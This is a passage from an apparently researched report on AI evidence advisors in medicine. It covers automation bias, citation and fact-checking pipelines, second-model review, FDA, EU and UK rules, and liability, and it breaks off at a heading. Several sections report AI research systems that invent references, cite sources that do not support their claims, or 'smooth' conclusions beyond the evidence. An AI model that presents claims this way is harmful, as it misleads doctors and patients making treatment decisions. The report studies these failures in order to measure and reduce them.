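Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also reinforce a mistake if the AI makes the same one. When asked how urgently to send the patient for care, 62% of the physicians first chose a stress test within two or three days, when the right answer was the emergency department. GPT-4 gave the right answer at the time of the study, but by May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. If it did, a physician who had already chosen the stress test would probably have felt surer of the wrong answer.

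Forming a proper view on a research question first could mean reading the trials, which defeats the purpose of the advisor. A doctor can more realistically spend a few seconds writing one line, such as "I'd stop, because of the bleed".

A product could also require a reason for agreeing. Drug-warning software often asks doctors to explain why they override a warning, which makes agreeing the easier choice. Requiring a reason for agreeing too would remove that advantage. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from a flight simulator study in which making people responsible for the result reduced automation bias, presumably because they expected to have to justify what they did.

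But an AI evidence advisor supplies its own reasons, and a busy doctor can paste one of them into the box. A specific question would be harder to answer by pasting. For example, before accepting the advice about the lower dose, the doctor might have to answer "Did the trials include people with an earlier stomach bleed?" Someone would have to choose that question, though, and an advisor that had overlooked the fact that the trials excluded these people would be unlikely to ask it.

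Each doctor would spend little extra time. At 30 seconds a question, the average clinician in the JAMA study, who sent OpenEvidence about 285 questions, would have spent about 2.4 extra hours over the whole period. Acceptance may be the bigger obstacle, since many doctors use these tools because they are quick and could switch to a product without this step.

### Showing the passage and the case against

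An advisor could display, next to each claim, the sentence from the trial report that supports it. People defer to software more when its output is harder to check, as Liu and colleagues note, so making claims easier to check should reduce this deference. This design should also meet less resistance, because physicians in the chest-pain experiment asked for chatbots to cite the evidence behind their recommendations.

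Explanations can backfire, as they did in the skin-image experiment when the AI was wrong. A passage from a trial has one advantage over the advisor's own explanation, because the trial's researchers wrote it and it may contradict the claim beside it. Readers still have to notice the contradiction, and many students in Lyell's prescribing experiment missed a danger on a page they had opened.

It also matters which passage the advisor shows. If an advisor claims that the lower dose prevents clots, it will probably show the sentence about clots and leave out the one about the trial excluding people with an earlier bleed. A fixed rule could help by requiring the product to show who was eligible for each trial and who was not, whatever the claim is. But a passage can't reveal a risk that the advisor never mentioned.

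Showing reviewers the case against the advice could reveal some risks that the advice omitted, but a language model can also argue fluently against right advice. Suppose a counterargument raises the share of mistakes that a reviewer corrects from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of right advice that the reviewer makes wrong from 2% to 5%. Accuracy after review then rises from 80.6% to 84.5% if the advisor is right 70% of the time, but falls from 92.2% to 91.5% if it is right 90% of the time. Showing a counterargument with every answer would therefore suit weak advisors better than strong ones, though showing it only with doubtful answers could avoid this problem.

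A milder version would list the facts that would change the advice, such as "This would not apply if you have ever had serious bleeding." The woman with the clot could read that in seconds and check it herself without knowing anything about trials.

### Preparing questions for a doctor

An advisor can also help the patient prepare for an appointment without making a recommendation. This gives the doctor no conclusion to copy from the advisor, and it leaves the advisor to read the research while the doctor examines the patient and applies what they know about them.

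In the Chinese trial of PreA, preparing with the chatbot shortened patients' consultations with specialists. Tao and colleagues found no significant difference in the history-taking or physical examinations that the specialists recorded, so the shorter visits don't seem to have compromised either. But PreA's report was more than a list of questions, because it also suggested diagnoses. And patients spent more time with the chatbot than the specialists saved.

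For the woman with the clot, a useful list of questions might include whether the trials of the lower dose enrolled anyone with an earlier stomach bleed, what caused her own bleed, and whether that cause is still present. Her doctor could answer the last two from memory or her records, but would have to look up the first. Answering all three would take longer than approving a recommendation, and a patient without a doctor would have nobody to ask.

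## Checks run by software on citations and claims

The woman's doctor would have to look up whether the trials of the lower dose enrolled anyone with an earlier stomach bleed. Software can search the trial reports for that in seconds and do the same for every other claim in the AI evidence advisor's answer, which no doctor has time to do.

Suppose the advisor wrote that a lower dose prevents clots without causing more serious bleeds, and cited a trial. A checker has to determine whether the trial exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether it is good evidence, and whether the advisor left out contrary evidence, such as another trial with more bleeding. A database lookup can show whether the trial exists, and the trial report usually shows whether it supports the sentence. The quality of the evidence is harder to check, because it depends on things the report may not mention, such as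 a later retraction or the results of other trials. Omitted evidence is harder still, because the checker has to find the missing trial itself, and its search may fail for the same reason the advisor's did.

### Whether the source exists

Researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers by looking up each reference's identifier in PubMed or Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, and comparing the record with the details in the citing paper. They found 4,046 likely fakes, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). An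 advisor could cite a genuine paper that relies on one of these fakes, and a check of the advisor's own references would not catch it.

Chatbots used to invent references often. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024) reported that in tests from January 2024, models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. Web search has mostly solved this for chatbots, but systems that write whole research papers still invent references. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al.) compared six such systems in medicine. The share of invented references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8% across systems, according to a review of the work on PREreview. Adding a step that verifies and repairs citations raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9, so developers can fix most of these errors.

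### Splitting an answer into atomic facts

To check whether sources support an answer, software first has to divide it into claims small enough to be simply right or wrong. An atomic fact is a statement that contains a single piece of information. Jung and colleagues built a pipeline for SciConBench that extracts these facts. For the sentence "The lower dose works well, and it caused no more major bleeding", it would go roughly as follows:

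1. Software separates the sentence from the rest of the answer.
2. A language model splits it into "The lower dose works well" and "It caused no more major bleeding".
3. The model replaces "it" with "the lower dose".
4. A smaller model fills in missing comparisons and conditions, giving "The lower dose caused no more major bleeding than a dummy pill in adults who had finished treatment for a clot".
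5. The smaller model discards facts that don't help to answer the question.
6. It also removes facts that repeat another fact from the same sentence.

To measure precision, a separate model, the judge, labels each fact in the AI's text as supported, contradicted or not supported by the Cochrane review. To measure recall, the judge checks the facts in the review against the AI's text.

The fourth step is important because a claim about bleeding can be true of one group of patients and false of another. But the model could add a condition that the advisor never stated, which would make a careless claim look careful. This seems to be rare, since two doctors examined 469 extracted facts and judged 96.4% faithful to the original sentence.

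A bigger weakness is that splitting an answer into separate facts removes the reasoning that connects them, and ChatGPT Health's error in the asthma case was in that reasoning.

### Whether doctors are a reliable standard

Jung and colleagues compared the labels from the AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with those of the two doctors, who agreed only 69% of the time on precision. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

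κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement here, so kappa is (0.69 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.52.

| Who is compared | Kappa for precision | Kappa for recall |
|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | 0.519 | 0.658 |
| The AI judge and each doctor, on average | 0.512 | 0.695 |

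The judge therefore agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor does. It is a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but one doctor is an unreliable standard. If the two doctors made errors independently, and chose each of the two wrong labels equally often, 69% agreement would mean that each was right only about 82% of the time. Some of their disagreements may also be legitimate differences in how they read the evidence, as Jung and colleagues point out. A third doctor settled the disagreements, which gives a better standard than any one doctor could.

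A judge's consistent mistakes distort a benchmark's averages more than its random ones, which largely cancel out over thousands of facts. If a judge always treated "may reduce deaths" and "reduces deaths" as the same claim, every system that overstated certainty would score too high.

Experts are also slow. They needed about six minutes per fact, so one doctor would take three hours to check an answer with 30 statements. Two doctors, with a third to settle disagreements, would need about seven hours. Even with one doctor per answer, checking the answers to one in 10,000 of the questions that clinicians sent to OpenEvidence would take about 81,000 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 answers would take 1,200 hours and still measure an error rate of around 10% to within about three percentage points. It makes more sense to have experts test the software on a sample than check answers routinely.

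Doctors agree much more on narrower questions. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians judged, yes or no, whether a cited observation supported a claim, and reached a kappa of 0.87. Agreement between the physicians and a GPT-5.5 judge was 0.82. The sample deliberately included many fabricated claims, which may have been easy to spot, and the task was easier than comparing a claim with a whole Cochrane review.

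Most disagreements with GPT-5.5 concerned claims that required a small inference. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. In one example, the source advised against a drug for patients whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no change of dose. The stricter reading is defensible in this case, because a warning about very poor kidney function doesn't establish the right dose for everyone else.

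### How often citations support the claims

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. The pipeline splits each answer into statements, downloads the cited sources and checks whether at least one source supports each statement. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that their sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no supporting source.

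Newer models have the same problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on general research questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%. A user who checked only that a link worked and looked relevant would learn little about whether the source supported the claim.

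When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models had too much information to keep track of. The scoring may also have contributed, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation was not meant to cover. Still, the result is a reason for caution about "deep research" modes, which users may trust more because these modes read more sources.

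### Finding the component that caused the error

A research system often consists of several AI agents that pass material to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner makes an outline, searchers collect passages, researchers write notes from them, and a main agent assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify which agent caused a citation error.

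The software starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support, and compares it with the material that the last agent received. If that agent invented something or lost a citation, the search ends there. If the sentence matches the material, the software repeats the test on the agent that supplied the material, and continues back until it finds the error or reaches the original web page.

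The main agent caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, compared with 52.6% and 100% in two other systems. AI-Q's main agent made mistakes in 31% of sampled sentences and its researcher agents in 71%, but many of the researchers' mistakes never reached the final report. The method also counts an error against the main agent whenever that agent uses an uncited note written by another agent, which probably inflates the 84.7%.

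About 30% of the main agent's errors were fabrications, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. A fabrication could mislead the woman with the clot, while a true claim with a missing citation would only be harder for her to check.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the main agent passages from the original sources instead of the researchers' notes. The other added a single instruction not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 65% to 70%, leaving about 30% without adequate support. The gains are uncertain because these figures have standard errors of three to four points. The tracing method's verdicts matched those of human annotators for only 76% of 50 sentences.

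### Weak evidence and missing evidence

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore measures separately whether a source supports a statement and whether the source is credible.

MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes what can happen without the second check. Librarians asked the research tool SciSpace whether an article had been retracted, and it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." The article had been retracted, but SciSpace had probably stored an earlier copy. Another tool, Consensus, returned the article without a warning. Checking the article against a list of retracted papers would have caught this, but no such list exists for trials that were merely small, short or badly run. A person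 or a model has to judge those trials, and GPT-5 did badly at classifying the quality of evidence in systematic reviews.

An advisor can leave contrary evidence out of its report even after finding it. Yu and colleagues had an AI judge examine 100 reports from each of two research systems. The judge found that the first system had overlooked conflicting sources or relied too heavily on one source in 10 reports, and the second had done so in 23.

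*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) presents a checker for "smoothed" conclusions. A conclusion is smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower than the conclusion suggests. For each conclusion in a report, one agent searches the cited documents for support, and a second, the "skeptic", searches them for exceptions and contrary results. The software groups both kinds of evidence by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

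On one set of research questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The paper's examples come from fields such as machine learning and mathematics, so the rates may differ for medical advice. The judge also seems somewhat too strict, or at least hard to agree with, because when it gave a score of 3 or more, a human annotator did the same only 62% of the time.

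Smoothing happens partly because the agents open few of the pages they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They relied on search results for the rest, which may leave out a trial's exclusions. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Giving it only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

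The skeptic agent reads only documents that the report already cites. In the case of the woman with the clot, it could find a sentence about excluded patients in a trial the advisor cited, but not a second, uncited trial with more bleeding. Finding the second trial would take a new search, and even the best system in the DeepEvidence test missed more than half of the relevant trials.

### Review by a second model

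A company can also have a second model review each answer before the user sees it. Suppose 10% of an advisor's answers are wrong, and the second model misses a fifth of those errors. If someone corrects every error it catches, 2% of the answers will still be wrong.

This assumes that the second model is equally likely to catch any error. But two models may have learned the same mistaken claim from the same websites, or may both overlook the same exclusion in a trial. Suppose the checker shares half of the advisor's errors, which make up 5% of all advice, and never catches them. If it also misses a fifth of the other half, that adds another 1%, so 6% of the advice is still wrong.

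The checker will also flag some good advice. The table assumes that it wrongly flags 10% of the right answers:

| Out of 1,000 answers | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers missed | 20 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 31% |

Adding more checkers would not help much if they all missed some of the same errors. If there were three, and each independently missed a fifth of the other errors, the share of wrong advice would fall from 6% to just over 5%. If their false alarms were also independent, 27% of the right answers would be flagged by at least one checker.

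In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions, mostly about cancer treatment. The model then split its answers into individual claims, checked each one against medical guidelines and rewrote those it judged false. Across four sets of questions, it caught between 46% and 78% of the false claims and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the true ones. It did worst on 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings, where it missed more than half of the false claims.

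Using the same model to write and to check should make shared errors especially likely. But the study can't show how many of the missed errors were shared, because the software may have retrieved the wrong part of a guideline.

Checking improved half of the answers about the real cases and made only 7.5% worse. Some of the harm occurred because the model wrongly flagged true facts and replaced 17% of them with false ones. The whole process handled about ten times as much text as writing the answer alone.

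Vladika and colleagues could also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Adding four worked examples to the model's instructions raised the share of false facts it caught from 44% to 78%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 61%. They preferred to catch more errors, which makes sense when the software can easily recheck a flagged fact, but less sense if every flag goes to a doctor. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1% per fact, an answer with 30 true facts would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

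There is less evidence on how often different models share errors. Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges tend to favour their own output. This is a reason to choose a checker from another company or to combine several model families, as the traffic-light ratings for physicians did.

A single model's overall rating may also be unreliable. When Shi et al. had one model evaluate the six medical research systems, it gave the lowest rank to the system that came first in their fuller evaluation, which included automatic citation checks. Some of the difference came from the scoring method, since the fuller evaluation gave credit for sound citations.

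A company can estimate how many errors its checker misses by having experts examine answers that the checker passed. In the example, if the company withholds every flagged answer, 2.4% of the remaining answers are wrong when the models share no errors and 6.9% when they share half. Experts who examined 200 of these answers would expect to find about 5 wrong ones in the first case and 14 in the second. This would take 600 hours at three hours per answer. Testing the checker on planted errors would take less time, but it could miss shared errors entirely because the planted errors may not be ones that both models would make.

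## Rules before and after release

A company can run all of these checks on its AI evidence advisor, but few rules require it to. In the United States, the agency best placed to require them is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. Makers of riskier devices must get the FDA's permission before selling them and report serious injuries afterwards. Whether these rules apply to an advisor depends mostly on what its maker intends it for and who uses it.

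### Decision support for professionals

US law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that recommends a drug for a blood clot seems to fit. But in 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, in a subsection of the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions for the exemption. The software must:

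- not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing
- work from medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies
- support or give recommendations to a health care professional
- enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely mainly on the software

An advisor that reads trials for doctors can meet the first two conditions fairly easily. The third is harder because the FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific directive. The FDA relaxed this a little in January 2026, and it no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate.

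The woman with the clot has several reasonable options. An advisor that gave her doctor a single recommendation, to keep her on a lower dose, might therefore be a regulated device, while one that ranked the lower dose first and stopping second might be exempt. Her doctor could easily do the same thing in both cases. The distinction is also unclear, since one of the FDA's examples of a single appropriate option is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, and doctors often have a choice of antibiotics.

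Two of the FDA's examples show what the fourth condition means for an evidence advisor. Both programs rank drugs for a patient by the results in a database of clinical studies. The first, for cancer, is exempt. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, an account of how the studies were selected, and a note of which ones best match the patient. The second, for depression, is a device because it leaves out the full reports, the best-matching studies and the warnings on the drug labels.

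These are good requirements. If an advisor had to show which trials best matched the woman, her doctor would be more likely to notice that none of those trials included people with an earlier stomach bleed. Some current systems might struggle to comply, given that the research agents in Singha Roy's study opened as few as 2% of the pages they cited.

But software can meet this condition if doctors are able to check its advice, even if they don't. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment had a drug reference on the same screen and still accepted most of the wrong alerts. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias and denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because the doctor has too little time to check. Beyond that, it says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis of the advice.

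The FDA published this revision on 6 January without asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the lack of a comment period unusual for changes of this size. Critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions are law. The health secretary can withdraw the exemption for particular software that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

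### Why advice to patients falls outside the exemption

The exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals, meaning people licensed, registered or certified to provide care. It depends on the professional to check the recommendation, which most patients can't do. The FDA therefore treats software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes.

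The FDA leaves many low-risk software functions alone even when they meet the definition of a device. A company can also argue that its product doesn't meet the definition because it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

That disclaimer counts, but it isn't decisive. Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, intent is objective, and regulators can infer it from a company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA added design to this list in 2021. It also confirmed that a company's knowledge of how people use its product can be evidence of intent, as Outsourced Pharma (2021) reports. The rule limits the use of such knowledge as evidence when health care providers use a lawfully marketed product for a different purpose, but that limit doesn't obviously cover a chatbot for the public.

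The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, written by two students, uses this rule against ChatGPT Health. The article argues that people will predictably use the chatbot to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor, and that if OpenAI does nothing to prevent this, the lack of guardrails is part of the product's design and shows what OpenAI intends.

This argument would also apply to search engines, which people use to avoid seeing a doctor but few would call medical devices. OpenAI's features and advertising are better evidence. It built a product that connects to medical records, and it advertises that its model can weigh the options a doctor has discussed. Both seem intended to help people decide on treatment.

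Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. This wellness exclusion covers a chatbot's advice on jogging but not its advice on blood thinners, because the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) rules out products that offer "treatment guidance intended to inform or direct medical management". If one chatbot gives both kinds of advice, the FDA can assess the device function separately.

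The better reply is that a chatbot provides general information, as a textbook does. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, took this view in a television interview on the day of the January revision. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* quotes him as saying "we're not going to outrun that lion" about products such as ChatGPT and Google that only supply information. The reply works for a chatbot that explains what the trials of a lower dose found, but it is much weaker once the chatbot has read the woman's records and told her to stay on the drug. In the same interview, Makary said the FDA didn't want people changing their medicines because of a rough estimate from a wearable device, and a chatbot's advice could also lead people to change them.

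A personal treatment recommendation is therefore probably a device function under the wording of the law, even if it comes with a disclaimer. In practice, commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's current oversight, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

The result is somewhat backwards, because patients are worse than doctors at spotting errors, yet a company that sells to patients has so far needed only a disclaimer. A company that sells to doctors has a legal reason to show its sources, since it may otherwise lose the exemption.

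### What the FDA may do next

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It poses 26 questions (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026) and had drawn hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies when Reuter wrote *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The paper is not policy yet, and the FDA states on the paper's web page that it is not even draft guidance. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years to arrive (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

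The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice about blood thinners would rank high on the second criterion, since a clot or a bleed can kill. The first criterion is less convincing. A chatbot that only summarized the trials, and left out the bleeding, would rank below one that made a recommendation, even though a patient might stay on the drug either way.

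Covington notes that the paper also leaves open which functions count as devices, the question that matters most for consumer chatbots. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part approach but asks the FDA not to apply it to software that isn't legally a device. Some patient advocates want broader oversight, including Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient, who told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

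The FDA suggests a "competency-based assessment" before release, modelled on the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors go through. The exam would be the easiest part to run and probably the least informative, because the chatbots in Bean's trial did much better on written scenarios than the people using them.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would work only if the monitoring could detect bad advice, and counting clots can miss it. In the earlier invented example, the risk of a clot within a year was 2 in 100 after sound advice to stop the drug and 10 in 100 after bad advice. If 500 people stopped on an advisor's recommendation, about 10 would have a clot if all the advice was sound and about 50 if all of it was bad, a difference that would be easy to notice. But if the advice was bad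 only for the 25 people with some unusual feature in their history, the expected number would be 12, too close to 10 to reveal the problem. To find errors like these, a company would have to check a sample of the advisor's answers.

### Europe and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software meant for professionals. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions can be a medical device even though doctors use it, while the FDA lists such alerts among its examples of exempt software. In the EU, most software that informs treatment decisions needs approval from an outside body. The strictest class covers decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm, which could well include decisions about blood thinners. The purpose a company states for its software still matters, so a disclaimer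 might help it in the EU too, but its advertising also counts.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which can include AI in health care. According to Epstein Becker Green, these duties include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and transparency. They are law but don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

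OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the launch of ChatGPT Health. Epstein Becker Green links this to the AI Act, but the Act is not law in Switzerland or the UK, and its high-risk duties had not yet taken effect anywhere. Medical device and privacy rules may have mattered more. Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same health questions.

The UK has no general AI law. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose. The device regulations, which date from 2002, let makers of many low-risk products certify those products themselves. Tighter rules on how devices are monitored after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care.

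### State laws and the FTC

US states have been busier than Congress. The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states, most of them narrow. Few concern whether health advice is right:

- **Utah** has required chatbots that act like therapists to disclose that they are AI since May 2025. It also limits their advertising and their use of personal data.
- **California** has barred AI products since January 2026 from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. An earlier law requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's care unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.
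- **Illinois** banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025.

A chatbot that didn't pose as a doctor could obey the California laws and still give the woman dangerous advice. Some of these laws may not last, because a December 2025 order from President Trump directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws the administration objects to. Epstein Becker Green suggests that state medical boards could also ask whether a chatbot with access to someone's records is practising medicine without a licence.

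The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, whether or not their product is a device. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, any of which could involve health advice, though that is not the stated focus. The FTC's powers suit false advertising better than bad advice. The agency could ask a company to prove a claim that its advisor was as accurate as a Cochrane review, but a wrong answer about blood thinners would be harder to call deceptive if the company had promised nothing.

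### What institutions could require

Regulators, hospitals and insurers could ask for much more than the law now does.

| Measure | In force | Proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with real users | For some regulated devices | For consumer chatbots |
| Independent audits on fresh questions | No general rule for health advice | The FDA is considering benchmark tests for generative AI devices |
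| Incident reports | For regulated devices | For chatbots outside the device rules |
| Version records | For regulated devices, and for high-risk AI in the EU once the postponed duties apply | FDA files on the underlying models |
| Disclosure of advertising | General bans on deception, and Utah's limits for therapy chatbots | Rules written for evidence advisors |

A regulator could require a company to test its product with real users and show that they decide better with it than without it. Bean's trial was designed to make this comparison, and its chatbot users chose the right level of care at most 44% of the time. A trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 44% to 54%. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford a trial of that size and could repeat it for each major version.

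**Audits on fresh questions.** An auditor needs questions whose answers the model can't have seen in training. New Cochrane reviews are the obvious source, but few are published. Jung's newer test set had 185 reviews from about 15 months, or roughly 12 a month. With 185 questions, an auditor could measure an error rate of around 10% to within about four percentage points, which is enough to identify a bad product but not to rank good ones. An auditor who wanted results every quarter would have to commission new questions from experts. The auditor should also submit the questions through ordinary accounts, so that the company can't give the test special treatment.

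**Incident reports.** Makers of regulated devices in the US generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. Extending this rule to chatbots would help with dramatic cases but miss most of the harm from bad advice about evidence. At the invented risks above, if an advisor wrongly told 1,000 people to stop a blood thinner, about 100 of them would have a clot. About 20 of those would have had one without the advice, and nobody could tell which 20. Doctors who see a patient's printout can spot a wrong answer before anyone gets hurt, so a hospital would learn more by collecting reports of bad advice than by waiting for injuries.

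An AI advisor may answer the same question differently next month because the company has changed the model or the search has found other pages. To investigate a complaint, someone needs a record of the model version, the sources it opened and the exact answer. This is harder when a company builds its advisor on another company's model, which may change without notice. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect such changes. It has also proposed that model developers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to reference in their own applications.

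**Disclosure of advertising.** Advertising by drug and device companies keeps OpenEvidence free. This doesn't show that its answers favour those companies, but a doctor who reads about a blood thinner should know if the drug's manufacturer bought the space beside the answer. Disclosure can't show whether the money affects the advice. A hospital could test that by asking the advisor about pairs of similar drugs, only one of which is advertised there, and checking whether it recommends the advertised drug more often than the evidence supports.

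Companies and hospitals disagree about who should do this work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. They have a point about testing, since a small clinic can't run a trial, but developers have an interest in good results, so the audits should be independent. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well over time but that this is "not always happening". Large academic hospitals do a lot of their own checking, Owens said. Patients at home have no institution to do this for them.

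### Standards for evidence synthesis

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which produce systematic reviews, set rules for using AI in a joint position statement in 2025. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it doesn't compromise the quality of the review. They must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as which studies to include or how biased a trial is. They remain responsible for the whole review, including the parts that software produced. The four organisations endorse the RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations, under which developers should also be open about how they tested their tools and where the tools fail.

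These standards apply to people who write reviews for the four organisations, and chatbot companies don't have to follow them. A hospital could still put them in a contract and ask the company for test results on each step, from searching for studies to appraising them, instead of one overall accuracy figure. The results might show that a product is good enough to find trials for a doctor but not to rate their quality.

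The rule on responsibility is the hardest to apply to chatbots, because their answers don't have named authors who are responsible for every judgement, as a Cochrane review does. When the woman with the clot asks a chatbot for advice, its terms of service leave her to judge whether the advice is sound.

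## Who is liable when the advice causes harm

Terms of service don't settle who pays when the advice is bad. Suppose the woman with the clot stays on the lower dose because a chatbot recommended it, and six months later she is in hospital with a second stomach bleed. She could sue the company behind the chatbot, and perhaps her doctor. In the United States, she would struggle to prove that the advice caused the bleed.

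### What a claimant has to prove

Most injury claims are for negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful company would have, and that this injured her. Courts sometimes judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If checking for retracted trials costs two cents an answer and prevents a $100,000 injury once in a million answers, it prevents an average of ten cents of harm per answer, and a company that skips the check looks careless.

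Under strict product liability, an injured person would have to show that the product was defective, either in its design or because it lacked a proper warning, and that the defect injured her, but she would not have to show that anyone was careless.

Under both theories, she has to show that the drug more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose 3 in 100 people like her have a serious bleed within a year on the lower dose, and 1 in 100 without the drug (the numbers are invented). If she bleeds, the chance that the drug caused it is two in three, which is enough. If 2 in 100 would bleed without the drug, the chance is only one in three. She would lose, and so would everyone else in her position, even though the drug caused a third of their bleeds.

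She also has to show that sound advice would have changed her decision. Her doctor had told her she could stop or continue, so she might have continued anyway. If there is a 70% chance she would have stopped, the chance that the bad advice caused her bleed is 2/3 × 0.7, or about 47%, which is slightly too low to prove causation.

### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

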